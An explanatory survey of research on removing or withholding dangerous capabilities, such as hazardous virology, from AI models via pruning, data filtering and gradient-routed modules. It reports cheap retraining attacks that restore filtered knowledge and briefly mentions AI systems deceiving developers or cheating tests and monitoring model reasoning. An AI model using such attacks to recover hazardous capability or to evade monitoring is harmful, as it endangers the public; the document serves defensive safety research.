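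The comparison also leaves out the training that went into the general model. *Small LLMs* (2026) counts that training data too. One of its experiments took a model trained on 200 billion tokens, removed whole layers to halve its size, and retrained it on 50 billion more. The pruned model had an error of 2.54, compared with 2.64 for a new model trained on 50 billion tokens and 2.49 for a new model trained on the full 250 billion. These were general-purpose models, so the results don't directly show what would happen with a Python specialist, but they suggest that pruning's advantage comes largely from the original model's earlier training.

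Pruning therefore makes sense for a company that already has a general model. It is less attractive as a way to avoid having one, because somebody must still train the general model and keep it secure. A thief would presumably steal the general model instead of the pruned copy.

### Skills spread across a network

One result from the Python experiment counts against the idea of cutting out a skill. When Michaud and colleagues deleted random parts of Llama instead of the lowest-scoring parts, the model was worse at first, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, they removed half of the units and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. The model pruned by score took 5,365 steps of retraining to return to the original model's error of about 1.3. After the same number of steps, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301.

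If Python knowledge were confined to a particular set of units, deleting half of the units at random should have destroyed much of it. The model probably stores this knowledge across a large part of the network, alongside everything else. However, the scores were only estimates, which weakens the evidence. They correlated fairly well with the true effect of deleting a unit (0.80) but hardly at all with the effect of deleting a channel (0.05), so for channels the experiment more or less compared random choices with other random choices.

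Better ways of choosing what to prune seem to help. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (2025) reports a targeted method that kept an average score of 53.2 on one group of specialist tests, where the full Llama model scored 59.8 and three other pruning methods scored between 19.4 and 34.5. But the pruned "expert" also kept most of its general ability, averaging 51.4 against 64.1 for the full model, which is a drawback if the goal is a narrow model.

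A skill can also depend heavily on a few parts of a model that are used for other skills too. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught the general language model Qwen3-8B to predict the shapes of proteins. They then looked for attention heads, the components that relate one position in the input to another, that had learned to link the parts of a protein that touch. In a version trained only on protein structure, switching off the four best of these heads cut the accuracy score from 0.836 to 0.677, while switching off four random heads made almost no difference. The same ten heads linked touching parts in all eight versions that the researchers examined. In the original Qwen, seven of the ten match a word to an earlier copy of itself, so the new skill relies on components that the model already used for reading text. When the researchers switched off 32 or more heads, choosing those that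 scored lowest for linking touching parts did as much damage as choosing those that scored highest, so many other heads were contributing in ways that this score didn't measure.

This matters for safety because a small model is not necessarily narrow. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, which they list as a limitation. Retraining only on Python probably degrades some of a model's other knowledge, but they did not measure how much, or how easily someone could restore it. A developer who wanted to claim that a pruned model cannot help with virology would have to test it on virology. The alternative is to confine each skill to a known part of the model during training, before it can spread.

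### Protein models and self-driving cars

Michaud and colleagues accept that narrow training works in many domains, and protein structure is still a very good example. *SeedFold* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a model that beats AlphaFold 3 on most protein-related tasks in a standard benchmark. Its training set contains 180,540 structures from laboratory experiments and about 26 million that AlphaFold 2 predicted. Training on these predictions is a kind of distillation, and because the teacher, AlphaFold 2, is also narrow, no stage involves a general model.

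Biohub (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, trained a language model on about 2.8 billion protein sequences from across all of life and built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on it. ESMFold2 is better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Biohub also used it to design small proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and between 36% and 88% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target. The state of the art may have become proprietary since AlphaFold 3. According to Scientific American, Isomorphic Labs, a spin-off of Google DeepMind, has a more powerful drug-discovery model, but outside scientists can only guess how the company achieved its results.

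Lu and colleagues tested whether general knowledge helps with proteins. They trained two kinds of network on about 2,000 proteins, one starting from Qwen's parameters and the other from random ones, and let training change every parameter. The Qwen version was well ahead after 4,000 updates, but it had lost its lead by 16,000 and finished slightly behind. The test was small, with two runs of each kind, but it suggests that what Qwen had learned from text helped only early in training. That knowledge did help when the researchers froze Qwen's parameters and trained only a small set of additions, which is how they built RumiFold.

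RumiFold is a respectable protein model, but the specialists are still better. On 334 test proteins, it scored 0.840 for overall shape, where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold, an older specialist that also works from a single sequence, scored 0.871. AlphaFold 3 scored 0.937 using related sequences that RumiFold does not receive. RumiFold also isn't a pure test of a generalist, since it reads each protein through a component from Biohub's line of protein models.

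Self-driving has moved towards using general models. In May 2025, Michaud and colleagues reasonably gave self-driving cars as an example of systems that do not need a broad body of text. Seven months later, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) described a driving model with a component trained using Gemini, Google's general model. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the component can recognise the situation and prompt the car to turn around or take another route, whereas a system that only measures free space might drive past if the lane beside the vehicle is clear.

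Waymo's simulator has become more general too. Waymo (2026) built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so the simulator can generate scenes such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. According to Waymo, most of the industry's simulators are trained from scratch on the limited road data that their own companies have collected. Waymo has an interest in making that comparison, and it gives no figure for how much general knowledge improves the driving.

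Nvidia's driving model, Alpamayo, also contains a model that handles both images and language. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that this model writes out the reasons for a driving decision, and another part uses its internal state to plan the car's path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that, after extra training on driving and other physical scenes, the image and language model answered 66.2% of questions about road scenes correctly. General models of about the same size scored between 46.4% and 62.2%. The extra training helped, but Nvidia added it to a broad model rather than starting from scratch.

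This supports Aguirre's argument that safe driving takes extensive knowledge of the world. Protein data is plentiful and contains nearly everything a model needs to know about proteins. Driving data, however, is mostly missing the rare events that make driving difficult, and some of those events have little to do with driving. The model that runs in a Waymo car is a smaller one trained from the large one, and a separate program checks its planned paths. The smaller model has one job, but its training relied on a general model, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of Gemini's other knowledge it retains.

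### Specialist language models in 2026

Recent experiments with text mostly favour starting from a general model. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, compared training existing models further on the writing that surrounds computer code, such as bug reports and developers' discussions, with training new ones on it alone. The new models usually did much worse, both in the domain and at general language, and were competitive only when they were small and had plenty of data. Further training brought only small and mostly inconclusive gains in the domain, where the existing models were already about as good as this material could make them.

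General data can also help by preventing a model from memorising a small dataset, which is a different benefit from the curriculum in the parity task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, used 300 million tokens each of chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs. When models were fine-tuned on one of these alone, their error on new examples began to rise after roughly five passes through the data. When the same data made up 5% of pretraining, a model could go through it 33 times and still overfit less afterwards. A model of a billion parameters trained this way became better at proofs than one of three billion that trained on proofs only in fine-tuning. The method closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes in music, but only 23% in chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text. It produces strong specialists, but at least 95% of their pretraining is general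 text, so they are hardly narrow models.

Narrow models may have an advantage because engineers can fit their design to one domain. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports experiments on small models trained from scratch, in which researchers tuned the function that each unit applies to its input. Tuning helped on all seven datasets, but often only in the domain they had tuned for, and designs tuned for mathematics did poorly on ordinary language. A general model's design has to be a compromise between domains. The size of the benefit in large models is still unknown.

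A team at Apple asked how much general training specialists need before they go their separate ways. In the method of Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, one model trains on D tokens of everything. The developer then makes K copies, and each copy trains on D′ tokens from its own domain, for a total of

$$D_T = D + K D'$$

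When the total amount of training is fixed, more shared training leaves less for each specialist. The researchers illustrated this trade-off with two invented phone books of 80,000 entries each and a network too small to memorise both. When the books shared none or half of their entries and training was short, accuracy was highest when 20% to 40% of the training was on both books together. Accuracy fell with more shared training than that because one network could not memorise both books.

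They then sorted ordinary web text into 16 domains and trained models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. They calculate that, with large training budgets, a single general model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the specialists. This is the best evidence that splitting can improve performance. But all 16 specialists began as copies of the same general model, and larger models needed more of this shared training before splitting was worthwhile. A developer who wants 15 of them to know no virology would have to leave virology out of the shared training as well.

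## Keeping a capability out by filtering training data

A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check by hand, so a developer who wants to filter out virology needs software to find the documents about it. The software misses some of these documents and flags some that aren't about virology.

### Finding the documents

The developer first has to decide what the model should not know. Researchers usually choose a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject so they can publish their tests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from small language models while keeping knowledge of biology.

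O'Brien and colleagues began with about 15,000 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had marked as relevant. A language model extracted technical terms from them, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in these papers than in general biology. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training set. This word search took little computation and cleared almost 92% of the documents. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled examples, and the researchers removed documents that it scored above a threshold. Even the version of this procedure that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

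A more accurate classifier does not always make a better filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most accurate used a large general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag. Running it on all the training data cost too much, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model that was nearly as accurate. When they added the large model as a second check, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real training data. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered data to find out whether the filter works.

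### What the filter gets wrong

Two figures describe a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of removed documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the filter removed. On test documents, the word search in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% and a recall of 98%. In one version of the experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed everything that it flagged, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. If the test figures held for the whole training set, 1,000 documents would divide roughly like this:

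| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 35 | 1 |
| Not relevant | 45 | 919 |

The filter would thus remove more harmless documents than relevant ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose this tradeoff because a harmless document is easy to replace. But the training set had about 410 million documents, so missing even 0.6 relevant documents per 1,000 would leave about 250,000 of them in it.

The real precision is probably much lower than 44%, because about 36% of the test documents were relevant and the share among ordinary web pages must be far smaller. The word search and the classifier, with its threshold set at 0.5, together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If that is close to the true share of relevant documents, only about 9 of the 80 documents removed by the word search were relevant. The number of relevant documents it missed would also be smaller, perhaps 70,000.

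### Effects on hazardous biology and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, whether or not the text was filtered. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific papers and practice questions than the rest.

The researchers found that WMDP-Bio was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models all picked the right answer without seeing the question. They also ran a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the four answers side by side and the researchers check which one it gives the highest probability.

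| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word search only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word search, plus the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the harder version of WMDP-Bio, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. But even the unfiltered model was weak. The strongest models O'Brien and colleagues trained answered only about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and their models were not competitive with other open-weight models of the same size.

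Chen and colleagues report that accuracy on their weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the margin above guessing, which fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. By the same measure, the multiple-choice reductions in *Deep Ignorance* are 42% and 50%. The two studies used different questions and models, but both filters left much of the multiple-choice score. Some of the remaining score may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of the subject.

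### Where wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap

Chen and colleagues could make their filter stricter by lowering the threshold, but the main loss was in ordinary chemistry and biology. Much of what a weapons designer needs to know is also in textbooks, so no threshold completely separates weapons knowledge from ordinary science.

Removing whole documents is also rather crude. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from a training set of English documents because a few contained French phrases. Their method instead scores individual tokens. A word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, so their classifier uses the text on both sides of it. During training, they either replaced each medical token with a blank marker or left it visible but did not train the model to predict it.

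To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same error}}$$

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, blanking out tokens gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. Both numbers grew with model size. The models trained with medical tokens blanked out scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal on biology, and no worse on other subjects.

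These results are impressive, but a dangerous specialty within biology may be harder to isolate than medicine, which is a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary. The classifier also detects text *about* medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. Even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter considerably less effective, although a stricter threshold could compensate in larger models.

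Filtering also affects how well a model learns to refuse questions on the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on text with medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

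Doctors and vaccine researchers would still need a complete model. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could produce the complete model by adding the missing material later, instead of paying for a separate training run for each set of capabilities.

### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who has a model's parameters can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with their filtered models, training them on the relevant papers from WMDP for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted relearning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on Wikipedia articles did not restore the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject.

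Ten thousand steps is a small amount of training, since the 300 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such an attack costs about $50 in computing time, and that somebody with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands.

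A perfect filter automatically meets Shah and colleagues' standard for complete removal, because the model never had the capability, but that standard may be low. A filtered model that is a good generalist can already read scientific prose and reason about experiments, so an attacker only has to supply the specialist knowledge, and that may take little effort.

The data could be harder to get than the computing time. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues do not know how much of that material an attacker would need.

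Rathi and Radford's results are less favourable to filtering whole documents. They compared filtering with a leading unlearning method in models of 1.8 billion parameters. To recover its medical ability, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model, while the model trained with tokens blanked out needed 13 times as many.

### Filtering in biological sequence models

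Maiwald and colleagues ran the most relevant test for narrow models, because their models were narrow to begin with. They trained versions of ESM-2 with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. ESM-2 models learn by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries in the training set.

Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by effect correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 in the models trained without viral proteins. Both kinds of model improved equally on non-viral proteins. Most of the loss was in one viral family, the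 retroviruses, and some other families showed hardly any.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time, and most of the necessary sequences are public. Further training on permitted, non-viral laboratory data also recovered part of the ability to predict viral mutations, though an unfiltered model given the same training still did better. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) had likewise partly recovered the knowledge excluded from Evo 2, a genome model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants.

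Narrow biological models tend to be small, so they are cheap to train and retrain. Larger models may be more resistant. In the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite for language models. The protein experiments also did not measure whether a filtered model is less useful for causing harm. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the dangerous data. Controlling the data looks somewhat promising, because models trained without particular viral families mostly did not learn about them from other families.

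### Filters in released models

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it is safe to publish a model's parameters. According to Maiwald and colleagues, filtering has been the usual safeguard for biological models. The makers of Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3-open both left viral data out of the training data.

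Some developers of language models also filter their training data. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI used the same weapons filters for this open-weight model as for GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible by training it on biology tasks with access to the web. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level for biology. This test is more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but gpt-oss may have scored lower because it was a weaker model, so it is unclear how much the filter helped.

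Filtering for specific dangers is not yet routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detecting individual harms to future versions. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as a research question, though the company had already released two open-weight models. Outsiders often cannot tell what a company has filtered. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the large AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

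### Knowledge supplied at run time

A model can use information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A model that can search the web might find such a passage by itself.

The danger depends on what the model adds to what the user could find without it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the answer is in a paper anyone can find, the user could have read the paper instead. A capable model might do more than repeat the paper, for example by combining several papers or adapting a method to the user's equipment. The questions in this test were easy to answer from a single summary, so the test does not show how well a filtered model could do such work.

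Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using hazardous passages as well as recalling them. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but all of the safeguards failed when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the relevant passage.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model would at least be easier to monitor, because it would have to work through an unfamiliar subject in writing and a separate program could check the text. This requires the company to control the model and the model to write its reasoning down. A company that controls the model could also follow O'Brien and colleagues' proposal to connect it to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted user is asking. The model would then need no hazardous knowledge in its parameters, and the company could control access to the database as it would to any other file.

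### Facts and general skills

Filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour than against specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without any special knowledge.

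Filtering training data can keep a model from learning the details of one kind of attack, but not from learning general skills such as planning, or breaking a large task into steps. Recipes, computer programs, military histories and detective novels all contain plans, and a developer who removed them would have little left to train on.

Chen and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, propose using filters against misalignment as well, by removing papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers or cheat on tests. That might keep a model from learning specialist facts about particular tests and monitoring methods. It is less likely to prevent deception in general, because a model can learn about deception from ordinary fiction and news.

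## Separating capabilities into removable modules

Filtering the training data gives the developer one model with one capability profile, and any document the filter misses can affect parameters throughout the network. Gradient routing, the technique behind removable modules, lets the developer train on all the data while controlling which parameters each example can change. Researchers developed the technique in three steps between 2024 and 2026, progressing from toy problems to language models with five billion parameters.

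### Controlling which parameters learn

For each example, ordinary training moves every parameter a small step according to its gradient, the slope that shows how much the error would change if the parameter were slightly larger. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies the step by a number m that depends on both the parameter and the example:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \, m_j(x) \, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

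Here θⱼ is one parameter, x is the example, L is the error and η sets the size of the steps. In ordinary training, m is always 1. If x is a virology paper and θⱼ lies outside the virology module, the developer can set m to 0 so that the parameter does not change, though it still contributes to the prediction. The module can therefore rely on the rest of the network for grammar and general science and only has to learn what is specific to virology.

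*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) demonstrated this kind of separation in a network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilt the pictures from them. Training on the digits 0 to 4 could change only how the network computed the first 16 numbers, and training on 5 to 9 could change only how it computed the other 16. A new network trained to rebuild pictures from the second 16 numbers succeeded with 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. Leaving some digits out of the training data would not have had this effect, because a network trained on only one group of digits learned a code that also worked well for the other group.

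The researchers then tried to remove a subject, forests, from a language model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They counted a story as a forest story if it contained a word such as "forest" or "tree", and about a fifth did. They added extra units to some layers. The whole network was active for every story, but on certain words in the forest stories, the original units in those layers learned more slowly than the extra ones, or were even updated in the opposite direction. After training, the researchers deleted the extra units and briefly trained the remaining network on other stories to repair the damage.

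Filtering was still the most robust method when every forest story was labelled. When the researchers hid some of the labels, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

This early version was imprecise when tested on a larger model, with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed just 20 words and word pieces, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the error more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology papers (by 1.69). The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology documents. Afterwards, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text, so some of the removal had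 lasted. The results also depended heavily on which words the researchers routed, where they sent them and how strongly they blocked learning elsewhere.

### Reserving part of a network for biology

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less disruptive version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked the training signal as it passed back through the network, which also changed the gradients of parameters in earlier layers. Selective gradient masking computes every gradient as usual and then sets the unwanted ones to zero.

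The researchers tested the method by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 ordinary units for biology. On articles labelled as biology, the whole network was active but only the reserved part learned. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers turned the reserved part off so that the rest of the network would learn to work without it. They treated the remaining articles as unlabelled, and the whole network was active and learned from them. After training, they set every reserved parameter to zero.

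Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's classifier gave each article only one label, so an article labelled as medicine could contain plenty of biology. The researchers therefore compared their method with two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

Like Rathi and Radford, they measured the effect in computation, in this case by how much less an ordinary model would need to reach the same error. For biology, it would need 99% less to match the masked model, and 95% and 96% less to match the two filtered models. For the related sciences, it would need 38% less to match the masked model, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Masking thus removed slightly more biology than the strict filter while keeping more of the related sciences. It also caused a loss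 of general knowledge equivalent to about 6% of the training computation. The filtered models had no such loss, because they were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology.

The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model at biology.

| Method | Biology tokens needed for relearning |
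|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

RMU corrupts a finished model's internal processing of a subject. The 92 million tokens of training that masking withstood equal about two-thirds of all the biology in the original training set, so the attacker had to redo much of the original biology training. Some of this resistance may just be because the masked model was slightly weaker. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models had similar general knowledge, masking withstood about as much training as the weak filter.

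The results were much worse for a developer who wants to sell access to biology. Even with the reserved part switched on, an ordinary model could have matched the model's biology performance with 85% less computation. The reserved part was small, and the rest of the network had learned nothing from the articles labelled as biology. In a looser version, the researchers made the reserved part four times as large and let biology text change some shared parameters. An ordinary model could then have matched it with 30% less computation when the reserved part was on, and 88% less when it was off. A developer who only wants to remove a subject can use the strict version, but one who wants to serve customers both with and without access has to accept that some knowledge of the subject will leak into the shared parameters.

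### A core with optional modules

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), to serve many kinds of customer. Every layer has a large core, which is always on, and several small modules, one for each sensitive domain. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The input h_in is the list of numbers that reaches this part of the layer. E₁ is the core and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. If E₂ is the virology module, a virology laboratory would get E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in), and the public would get E₁(h_in) alone. The attention heads and everything else outside the modules count as part of the core.

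During training, the label on each batch of text determines what is active and what learns.

| Training text | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core; with probability p_cr, also one random module | All active parts |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always; core with probability p_as |

The first probability, p_cr, prepares the core for modules being switched on. If the core trained on general text only with the modules off, turning on the virology module could interfere with the core's ordinary work. The second, p_as, controls leakage. At 0, the core learns nothing from virology papers, and at 1 it learns from all of them. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simple case, in which the general parameters are frozen whenever the model trains on virology. But in the main experiments p_as was 0.5, so the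 core learned from about half of the virology batches.

The method has no learned router, although Roland and colleagues called it a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts" in an earlier abstract. The labels determine where knowledge goes during training, and the developer later chooses which modules each customer gets.

Four domains give 16 profiles: one with no modules, four with one, six with two, four with three and one with all four. Producing all 16 takes 16 training runs with filtering and one with GRAM, which also needs some extra memory to hold the modules.

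### The compute ratio

A model with its virology module off does not become completely ignorant of virology papers. It can still predict "the" and "of", and much of the general science. To measure what it has lost, Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model that trained on all the data:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training the baseline needed to reach this model's error}}{\text{the baseline's full training}}$$

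A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the finished baseline, and 0.5 means it is as good as the baseline was halfway through training. The developer wants a ratio near 1 for domains that are on and as low as possible for domains that are off.

To find the numerator, the researchers fit a curve to the baseline's error after s steps of training and read it backwards:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

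Take an invented case where s₀ is 0, α is 0.1 and the baseline finishes with an error of 2.50. If the model with its module off has an error of 2.63, its compute ratio is

$$\left(\frac{2.50}{2.63}\right)^{1/0.1} = 0.951^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Progress becomes very slow towards the end of a training run, so an error only 5% higher corresponds to 40% less training. The ratio is therefore fairer than raw error for comparing different subjects and model sizes, but it can also make a small difference in prediction look large. It does not measure whether the model could still help someone grow a virus.

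Roland and colleagues first used the measure on a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The stories covered 48 topics, and four of them, including alien encounters, got their own modules. The researchers gave the model the opening of a story about a boy who wakes to a strange whirring sound. The model continued with a small, glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

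On the same stories, raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for topics that were on from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for topics that were off from 0.69 to 0.89. A little retraining on the missing topics then brought the ratio for those topics to 0.97, so almost nothing had really been removed. With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but 0.87 with a module on. With p_cr at 1, the core came to depend on a module and scored only 0.79 alone. Intermediate values worked best for both probabilities.

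The table gives the results for those intermediate values. The adapters are small additions to a finished model, and the unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly when it is given unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
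| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's scores are very close to those of filtering in every column. Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because children's stories are much alike. In a separate test with 20 modules instead of 4, GRAM still kept the topics apart but removed them slightly less well.

### Four dual-use domains

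In the more realistic experiment, models with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised or secret code. The general data also included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the virology papers, so that the models could not score well on virology just by learning how papers are laid out.

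Roland and colleagues compared five profiles: the core alone, and the core with each of the four modules separately. Filtering required five training runs, while GRAM required one, which used the same amount of computation as the baseline. The four modules together added nearly 200 million parameters, but the model uses only the active modules in a calculation. GRAM roughly matched filtering on general text and in both enabled and disabled domains. The researchers could also turn a module up gradually by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. The model's skill in that domain rose smoothly while its general performance stayed the same, so a developer could in principle offer partial access.

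GRAM also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, whereas retraining undid most of what MaxEnt had removed. But this attack was weaker than the one on the Wikipedia model. The attacker had half a million tokens, 1.3% of the 40 million the baseline had seen from the missing domain, though the attacker could repeat them up to 200 times. The experiment does not show how much data would fully restore the capability. Even all 40 million tokens would be a small amount of training for anyone who had the papers.

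The saving is fivefold for the five profiles that the researchers compared. It is sixteenfold only if the modules also work in combination, which was not guaranteed because GRAM never has more than one module on at a time during training on labelled data. When the researchers switched on all four modules, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. This result is encouraging, but it does not cover the ten profiles with two or three modules.

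### Missing labels and absorption

All of these results came from correctly labelled data, which a developer with hundreds of millions of documents will not have. Roland and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with half of the labels missing, using models with 400 million parameters. The filter could remove only the labelled half of the virology papers, so the rest stayed in with the general text. For unlabelled text, GRAM kept the core and all the modules on and trained them all. With the modules switched off, GRAM's average compute ratio on the four domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

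Absorption is the proposed explanation for the surprising result that a model trained on all the virology papers knows less virology than one trained on half of them. Cloud and colleagues describe it in three stages. First, the virology module develops useful components from the labelled papers, such as units that respond to the names of viral proteins. Second, because the module is on when the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, these components help predict the text and reduce the error. Third, the smaller error means that the core learns less from the paper. Most of what the model learns from unlabelled papers is therefore stored in the module and is lost when the module is removed.

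An early experiment suggested that restricting one word to part of a model can cause related words to become tied to that part too. Cloud and colleagues trained a model so that the word "California" could affect only one number in its internal state. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the training had not restricted those words to it.

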